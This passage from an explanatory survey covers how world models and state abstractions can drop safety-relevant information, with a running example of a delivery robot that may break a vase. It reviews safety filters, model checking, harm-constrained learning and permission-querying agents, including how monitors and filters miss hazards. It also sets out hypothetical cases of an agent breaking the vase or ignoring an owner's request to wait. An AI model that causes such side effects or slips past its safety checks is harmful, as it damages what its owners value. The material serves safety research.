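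### When concepts are guaranteed to translate

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's model. Suppose an owner and a robot make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. The owner's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

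- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Measuring any sizeable region reveals it, and once it is known, the details of one region give no information about those of a distant region.

If $\Lambda$ is natural, it is a function of the robot's latent variable whenever that variable satisfies mediation. Redundancy means that each observation carries the information in $\Lambda$. A variable that satisfies mediation explains everything the observations have in common, so it must carry that information too. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. The robot's latent variable could be a copy of $X_1$ or of $X_2$, since either satisfies mediation, so a concept that is sure to be recoverable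 from it must be recoverable from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side that was. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

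The state of a single vase can fail the redundancy condition. Let $X_1$ be a photograph of the hall, where the vase stands, and $X_2$ a photograph of the kitchen. If the vase is intact half the time, independently of what $X_2$ shows, then $X_2$ leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it is intact, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. A model that omits the vase can still explain everything the two photographs have in common.

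The result changes if the photographs show the hall in the morning and in the evening. If nobody touches the vase in between, each photograph reveals its condition, and any model that explains what the photographs have in common must include it. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about properties that stay fixed while everything else changes. So whether the theorem covers the vase's condition depends on which observations both agents predict. The six-cell robot doesn't predict photographs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. World models trained only to predict their own next latent state need not predict photographs either.

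The theorem also only guarantees that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

### What a capable agent must know about the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a different reason for hope, based on what an agent can do. They consider an agent that accepts goals such as "reach this state, then that one". The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in the longest such sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability. They prove that its choices then reveal each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

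$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof extracts the probability by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot breaks a vase on 30% of its trips through a wide hall, and someone replaces the vase each time. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by turning left first and then breaking the vase on at most $k$ of the next 50 trips, or by turning right first and then breaking it on more than $k$. A capable robot chooses whichever option is more likely to succeed. It turns right for small $k$ and left for large $k$, and the experimenter can infer the 30% rate because the switch happens near $k = 15$.

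At a depth of $n = 51$ with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for this probability is about 0.10. It falls to 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. For a risk of 1%, the bound at a depth of 51 is 0.02, so an agent could pass while treating the risk as zero. Many accidents are rare transitions, which Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn. They also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not learn any transition probabilities.

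The method was tested on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

For an overseer, the appeal of this method is that it relies on the agent's choices and not on its answers. It doesn't require the agent to report anything honestly. But the conditions exclude a good deal of what matters for safety:

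- The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A vase that stays broken violates this, as does any irreversible harm.
- The agent must see the full state and choose its actions without randomness. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both requirements, though randomised agents need $\delta$ below one half. The condition that excludes irreversible harm remains.
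- The goals must concern the facts in question. A robot that can reach any position on request, in any order, needs an accurate model of positions. Its skill implies nothing about vases unless some of its goals mention them.

Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A robot that could break or spare the vase on command would satisfy the theorem, but it would still go through the hall if told only to deliver the parcel.

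### What people leave out when they plan

People have rich models of the world, and they don't use all of them for every plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, a study published in *Nature* in 2022, propose that people choose a simplified version of each task, called a construal. A construal $c$ includes some of the task's causes and effects and ignores the rest. Its value is

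$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan made with the construal, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real task, and $|c|$ is the number of effects included, which stands for mental effort.

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with a different set of seven obstacles. The whole maze was in view. Afterwards, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The pattern held when the obstacles disappeared before the first move, which forced people to plan the whole route in advance.

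To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. They showed 78 people two possible obstacle locations and asked which had been in the maze. The model predicted both accuracy and confidence. Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group of 88 people looked at them while doing an unrelated task, and another group of 80 followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. After adjusting for what these groups remembered, the model still predicted the planners' responses, but less strongly. In another experiment, people had to hover over obstacles with a mouse to see them, and the model predicted which ones they inspected and for how long.

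These results fit the idea that people leave out what a plan doesn't need, even when they can see it. But nothing in the mazes could cause harm. The only downside to a plan was the number of steps it took, so people were right to ignore irrelevant obstacles.

Applying the formula to the delivery example suggests how people could overlook a harm they would want to avoid. Suppose a person carries the parcel, the vase is intact, and the mental effort of considering the vase lowers a plan's value by 1. Someone who doesn't care about the vase gains nothing by considering it. Someone who values it at 2 should take the detour, which is worth 7.29, since the hall is worth only $9 - 2 = 7$. But considering the vase lowers the detour's value to 6.29, so by this formula they do better to ignore the vase and break it. They consider the vase only if they value it at more than 2.71. The penalty of 1 is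 arbitrary, but any positive penalty creates a range of harms that people would avoid if they considered them, but that aren't worth considering under the formula.

Ho and colleagues calculated the best construal by trying every combination of obstacles, but left open how people find a good one. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people build the construal as they go. They simulate a plan and add the objects they find where the simulation leads. The model makes good predictions while including only a small share of the objects. A process like this might include a vase in the robot's path, but probably not one in the next room that falls when a door slams.

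An agent with an accurate world model could therefore answer correctly when asked about the vase and still make a plan that ignores it. The person who approves the plan may also overlook the vase, even with a complete description to read, because someone checking whether a route gets the parcel delivered has little reason to think about what stands in the hall. The maze experiments didn't directly test how people review plans, because participants only made their own.

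## Constraining the choice of abstraction

A designer can limit the information an abstraction drops by restricting which states it may merge. The delivery robot has 22 ground states, because two of the 24 combinations (those with the robot in the hall and the vase intact) never occur. The position-only map reduces these to 6 cells, and each restriction makes that reduction smaller.

### Matching harm as well as reward

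The most direct restriction adds the harm function $C$ to the conditions for bisimulation. Two states may then share a cell only if they also satisfy

$$C(s_1,a)=C(s_2,a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Dean and Givan's algorithm can find the coarsest such cells if it starts by grouping states by reward and harm instead of by reward alone. It then splits any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeats. On the delivery robot, with a harm of 1 for breaking the vase, it runs as follows:

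1. The starting partition has five groups: the hall, the last position on the detour, the goal, the start with an intact vase, and everything else. The start with an intact vase is separate because only there does a clockwise move do harm.
2. "Everything else" splits into four: the start with a broken vase, the first detour position with an intact vase, the same position with a broken vase, and the middle of the detour. That makes eight groups.
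3. The middle of the detour splits by the vase's condition, because turning back now leads to different groups. That makes nine.
4. The last position on the detour splits for the same reason, which makes ten. Another round changes nothing.

Whether the vase is intact matters at the four positions from which the robot could still enter the hall and break it. It doesn't matter in the hall, where the vase is always broken, or at the goal, where the episode ends.

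*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses the same conditions on harm and transitions, but not the one on reward. It shows that any policy over such cells has the same expected harm in the ground states as in the abstract model. No cell is contaminated for that harm. The ten cells also work for any penalty on breaking the vase, so the designer can set the penalty later. With a penalty of 3, planning over them gives the detour when the vase is intact and the route through the hall when it is broken.

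A looser rule, merging by optimal action values with the penalty included, gives a slightly smaller model of eight cells, because no optimal plan turns back from the middle or the end of the detour. But this model can't predict the harm done by a robot that does turn back, as one that is still learning may well do.

The number of cells the robot needs depends heavily on how the designer defines the harm. Suppose ten vases stand in the hall and entering it breaks all that are intact. If the harm function counts broken vases, the robot needs $4 \times 11 + 2 = 46$ cells. If the owner wants a separate harm function for each vase, it needs $4 \times 2^{10} + 2 = 4{,}098$. In the single-vase case, including a second harm function for moving while the owner is asking the robot to wait leaves 19 cells for 22 ground states, so the abstraction barely reduces the number of states.

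The algorithm also needs a full model of the ground states, including how actions affect the vase, and it protects only what someone has written into $C$.

### Treating a doubtful cell as unsafe

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long had to reason about systems with too many states to list. In model checking, a program checks whether every possible behaviour of a system meets a requirement. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, combined this with abstraction and verified a processor circuit with more than $10^{1300}$ reachable states. The first version of the underlying algorithm, eleven years earlier, had handled a protocol with 20 states.

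Their abstract model has a transition from cell $c$ to cell $c'$ if any ground state in $c$ can move to any ground state in $c'$, however unlikely the move, rather than using averages. Similarly, a cell is a possible starting point if any of its members is, and for a safety requirement, a cell is unsafe if any of its members is.

This is sound because the abstract model includes every real transition. Applying the abstraction to each state in a real sequence $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ therefore gives a path in the abstract model, $\phi(s_0), \phi(s_1), \phi(s_2), \dots$. If the real sequence reaches an unsafe state, the abstract path reaches an unsafe cell. So if no abstract path reaches an unsafe cell, the real system is safe.

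Some abstract paths match no path in the original model, because an abstract path can join a move that is possible only from one member of a cell to a move that is possible only from another. Clarke and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to requirements about all paths, such as "the system never enters an unsafe state". If such a requirement holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the original, but one that fails in the abstract model may still hold in the original. The method also cannot guarantee that a robot will reach its goal, since an abstract path might lead through a door that is locked in the real house.

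For the delivery robot, the move from "start" to "hall" counts as unsafe and the detour passes the check. The robot never breaks a vase, even if intact vases are rare, but it takes the detour even when the vase is already broken.

#### Refining after a false alarm

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke, Grumberg and three others introduced in 2000, reduces such false alarms by splitting only the cells that cause them. Lecture slides from the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms (2012) describe the loop. The checker looks for a counterexample, which is an abstract path that violates the requirement. If it finds none, the requirement holds. Otherwise, it tests whether the real system could follow that path. If so, the system has a fault. If not, the counterexample is spurious, and the checker refines the abstraction where it was too coarse and starts again.

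Suppose the designer wants to certify the hall route for deliveries that begin with the vase already broken. With six cells, the checker reports that moving from "start" to "hall" may break the vase, which is spurious because the vase is already broken in these deliveries. Splitting "start" by the vase's condition removes the spurious report, and the hall route passes with seven cells instead of the ten that exact matching needs.

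The seven-cell model still produces false alarms. If the robot goes to the first detour position and comes back, the model allows for an intact vase again, because that position's cell covers both conditions of the vase. The designer would need to split that cell only when certifying a plan that turns back there.

Splitting isn't always necessary. *ETAS* (2026) describes a programming language for AI agents that checks a program's possible sequences of actions against rules, such as asking for approval first. When an abstract summary of the program covers both acceptable and unacceptable sequences, the system keeps a monitor running during execution to tell them apart. This works because the monitor can follow the actual sequence, whereas one that had only the robot's six cells would have no more information than the planner.

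When outcomes are random, a rule that counts every possible harm, however unlikely, can rule out nearly everything. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses probabilities instead, and bounds how much a policy's safety can differ between a discretised model and the original system.

#### Learning which regions are unsafe

All of this assumes that someone can list the real transitions. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) adapts the idea to an agent that starts with no model and learns that a state is unsafe only by entering it.

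While the agent explores, a statistical test checks whether it enters unsafe states too often. If it does, the method draws boxes that must cover every unsafe state visited so far and may include a limited share of the visited safe states. The method then merges neighbouring regions that have the same label and nearly the same transition probabilities. From this abstract model it extracts counterexamples, which are small sub-models in which the agent breaks the safety requirement too often. The agent practises in simulations built from these counterexamples, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state, before exploring again.

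The table compares this agent with an ordinary learner. Safety is the rate of safe exploration during learning.

| Task | Ground states | Abstract states | Safety, ordinary → guided | Reward, ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 3,200 | 30 | 0.30 → 0.57 | 0.92 → 0.99 |
| Slippery frozen lake | 64 | 50 | 0.34 → 0.44 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Grid with continuous positions | Infinite | 41 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.75 → 0.78 |
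| Mars rover | Infinite | 149 | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.95 → 0.86 |

Safety violations fell by about 29% on average. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 40.3%, but that is the average relative increase in the safety rate, which nearly doubled in the first task. The computation is fast at this scale, with the optimisation problems for the counterexamples taking between 0.1 and 4 seconds on average on a laptop.

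The guarantee is much weaker than the one from model checking because it covers only states the agent has visited. The agent treats all other states as safe until it learns otherwise, so it has to cause each kind of harm before it can learn to avoid it. That may be acceptable for a simulated rover, but it is a poor way to learn to avoid irreversible harm, such as breaking an heirloom.

Even a large log of labelled data doesn't restore the original guarantee. In their maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues also tested a filter that refuses every cell where the training data contain a hazard. With the separate safety encoder, the filter still accepted 1.1–1.3% of the hazards in new data and refused 42–44% of safe actions.

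### A separate abstraction for safety

The planner and the safety check don't have to use the same abstraction. In *AlwaysSafe*, the agent plans over the ground states and uses a smaller abstract model only to work out how much harm a plan would do. The agent has to maximise reward while keeping the expected total harm in an episode below a limit. At the start, it is given the abstract safety model but doesn't know the rewards or the full transition probabilities.

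To build that model, Simão and colleagues keep the features on which harm directly depends, then the features that influence those, and so on. Dearden and Boutilier's method works in much the same way but starts from reward instead of harm. For the delivery robot, starting from harm keeps position and the vase's condition, which gives 12 combinations. Merging states by harm alone gives five cells: one for each of the four positions from which an intact vase is still at risk, and one for everything else. A safety model can be this small because it doesn't need to record how to deliver the parcel.

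A small example shows why the planner still needs the ground states. The first move leads to situation 1 with probability 0.9 and to situation 2 with probability 0.1. Action $a$ causes a harm of 1 in either situation but earns a reward of 1 only in situation 1. Action $b$ is harmless and earns a reward of 1 only in situation 2. The safety model merges the two situations, and expected harm must not exceed 0.1.

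A policy over the merged cell can take $a$ at most 10% of the time, which gives an expected reward of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. A policy that distinguishes the situations takes $b$ in situation 2 and takes $a$ in situation 1 with probability $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%. Its expected reward is $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, with the same expected harm.

The better policy is risky while the agent is still learning. If its data are compatible with any probability between 0.8 and 1 for situation 1, an optimistic learner assumes 0.8 and takes $a$ there 12.5% of the time. The true expected harm is then 0.1125, which is over the limit.

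*AlwaysSafe* therefore tests each ground policy against the worst transition model consistent with the data. If the policy fails, one version of the algorithm tightens the harm limit and computes a new policy. If no tighter limit works, it falls back on the policy over merged cells. Simão and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never exceeds the harm limit during learning.

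The algorithm never exceeded the limit in any of the three test problems. On the two problems where the safety model was smaller than the full one, only the version that tightens the limit reached the best possible reward. The other versions remained too cautious. In the third problem, a walk along a cliff, an earlier algorithm without the safety model exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes.

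How much compression remains depends on the problem. The safety model had one state instead of three in the first problem and three instead of six in the second. In the cliff walk, harm depended on both coordinates, so there was no compression.

The limit applies to expected harm, so a policy that breaks an heirloom in one episode out of ten satisfies a limit of 0.1. The proof also assumes that the safety model is correct. Simão and colleagues leave approximate models to future work.

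#### Keeping detail near danger

A designer can also vary the level of detail from place to place. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies models that drop unlikely outcomes instead of merging states. In one example, a robot on a pavement has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. If its model ignores sliding, the robot may slide into the street without a plan and have to make one there.

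Their method adds detail to the states that lead to the street, because adding it only at the street would be too late. The vase's condition mattered throughout the detour for the same reason. In tests, the planner kept every outcome in states with at least a 25% chance of reaching a risky state, as estimated from thirty samples. In other states, it kept only the most likely outcome. They report that it replanned far less often in risky places and took no longer to run. But the probability threshold doesn't account for severity, so a rare disaster can fall below it. People also have to specify beforehand which features make a state risky.

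### Asking which features may change

People often can't list every harm in advance, but they can answer questions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes an agent that sorts the features of its world into three groups. The agent may change free features, such as its own location, but must never change locked ones, and it treats the remaining, unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

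The agent starts with the best policy that never reaches a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. For the delivery robot, this gives the right behaviour without any penalty. The robot takes the detour if the vase is intact and drives through the hall if the vase is already broken, because doing so then changes nothing.

Such a policy may be slow, so the agent can ask the user for permission to change a few features. It first finds the relevant features, which are those that some optimal policy would change under some set of permissions. In an example with a carpet, boxes and doors, this step excludes one box and one door because no optimal policy changes them. The agent then asks about the $k$ relevant features that minimise its maximum regret. Regret is how much more the agent could have gained by asking about a different set of $k$ features, given what the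 user actually permits.

Suppose the delivery robot works in a larger house with four routes and may ask about two features.

| Route | Features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Through the hall, pushing a box aside | Vase and box | 9 |
| Through the hall, going round the box | Vase | 8.1 |
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 7.29 |
| The long way round | None | 5.90 |

The robot compares the three possible questions by their worst cases:

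| Question | Worst case: what the owner would permit | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Vase and box | Carpet only | $7.29 - 5.90 = 1.39$ |
| Vase and carpet | Vase and box | $9 - 8.1 = 0.9$ |
| Box and carpet | Vase and box | $9 - 5.90 = 3.1$ |

The robot should ask its owner about the vase and the carpet. If it used a simpler method that starts from the fastest route, it would ask about the vase and the box. If the owner then protected the vase, the robot would have to take the long way round, even if the owner wouldn't have minded a dirty carpet.

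Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials in a simulated office with ten carpets. Their method's advantage was largest when the agent could ask about a moderate number of features, such as four of ten relevant carpets. The simpler method often did as well when the question could cover only a few features, and any method did when it could cover nearly all of them. Finding the $m$ relevant features can take up to $2^m$ planning runs, although shortcuts helped a lot in practice. Approximations affect only the quality of the question, because the agent stays safe as long as its actual policy changes nothing it lacks permission to change.

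The agent may have no safe policy to start from. In a follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh aim to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

The rule also forbids states in which a protected feature has changed, even if the agent didn't cause the change. If a cat might knock over the vase whatever the robot does, no policy counts as safe. The agent also needs a complete model that includes every feature it might ask about. A robot with just the position-only map can't ask about the vase.

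### Serving many tasks and constraints

A designer who doesn't know which harms will matter can require the abstraction to work for many rewards at once, like the multi-task abstractions studied by Walsh and colleagues and by Abel. States may then share a cell only if they match for every reward in the set, so adding a reward can split cells but never merge them. If the delivery robot must deliver to any position and also do a task that needs an intact vase, such as arranging flowers in it, the abstraction has to keep all 11 possible combinations of position and vase condition separate. If the set includes every possible reward on the ground states, no two states can share a cell.

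People can also specify a constraint after training. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a latent safety filter that takes an image of an unwanted outcome. To stop a robot from sweeping objects into one corner of a table, the user supplies an image of objects in that corner.

The system encodes the picture and measures how similar the result is to the current latent state. Raw latent states are poorly suited to this comparison, so a small additional network, the projector, learns to make similarity reflect a chosen quantity, such as the distance between objects' positions. Calibration on labelled pairs of images then sets the similarity threshold above which a state counts as a failure. During training, random images from the world model's data serve as constraints, so the filter learns to avoid any of them.

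Agrawal and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer. They ran each filter's fallback policy from 250 starting states where the car could still avoid the forbidden region.

| Filter | Starts from which the car stayed safe |
|---|---|
| True state, any constraint | 98.8% |
| Latent state, one fixed constraint | 90.8% |
| *AnySafe* | 92.4% |
| *AnySafe* without the projector | 83.6% |
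| *AnySafe* with the projected state in place of the latent state | 50.4% |

The filter that can accept new constraints did no worse than a latent filter trained for a single constraint. The last row shows that compression can remove information the filter needs. The projector had learned to compare positions, so its output left out the car's heading. Position is enough to determine whether the car is in the forbidden region, but determining whether it can still turn away also requires its heading. Using the projected state only for the constraint picture, and the ordinary latent state for the car, gave 82.8%.

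On a real robot arm sweeping small objects, *AnySafe* recognised a forbidden region that lay between two regions for which the researchers had trained separate filters. None of the fixed filters flagged it.

The filter can use only what the latent state retains. If an encoder gives an intact vase and a broken one the same latent state, a filter given a picture of the broken vase will forbid both or neither. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the constraint pictures resemble images from the world model's training, and the projector needs labels for the relevant kind of similarity. In their tests, every constraint was about where something was. A user who wanted to forbid wet or cracked objects would need a different projector, and possibly a different encoder.

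### Harms that nobody has named

The table compares what people must supply with how many cells the single-vase delivery robot needs.

| Constraint | What people supply | Cells needed |
|---|---|---|
| Match harm as well as reward | A harm function and a full model | 10 |
| Treat doubtful moves as unsafe | A definition of "unsafe" and all real transitions | 6, or 7 after one refinement |
| Use a separate safety model | A harm function and a model of what affects it | 5 for the check, with the planner using all 22 ground states |
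| Ask which features may change | A full model and some answers | 10, or 6 if the owner doesn't mind a broken vase |
| Serve many tasks | The set of tasks | 11 with the flower task |

If nobody had thought of the vase, the three methods that start from a harm function or a definition of "unsafe" would not protect it. A separate safety encoder has the same weakness because it learns from labels.

An abstraction that has to serve many tasks might happen to keep the vase's condition because one of those tasks involves the flowers. The robot would still break the vase, but a penalty for breaking it would then be enough to prevent this. Inverse-dynamics training has a similar benefit, since it favours keeping information about whatever the agent can change.

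Only the querying agent would protect the vase from the outset, because it needs permission to change anything. It doesn't have to know that anyone values the vase, but its model has to include the vase as a feature. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with agents that are unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It suggests learning from user feedback or changing the environment. Feedback generally comes after the agent has already done some damage, whereas moving the vase out of the hall protects it even if the robot's state leaves it out.

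*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* proposes avoiding situations where the world model's predictions are uncertain. This wouldn't protect the vase either, because a robot that has driven through the hall a hundred times can predict its own position there with little uncertainty.

The querying agent's default covers only changes that the agent might make, so it doesn't cover the owner's request to wait. The robot violates that request by driving to a permitted place at the wrong time, which doesn't change the request itself. To protect the request, someone has to make it part of the reward, the harm function or a rule on the robot's actions, and the robot has to keep a record of it. In a language-model agent, that record can be as short as a line of text reinserted after each summary. For the planner over cells, the record nearly doubles the number of cells, from 10 to 19.
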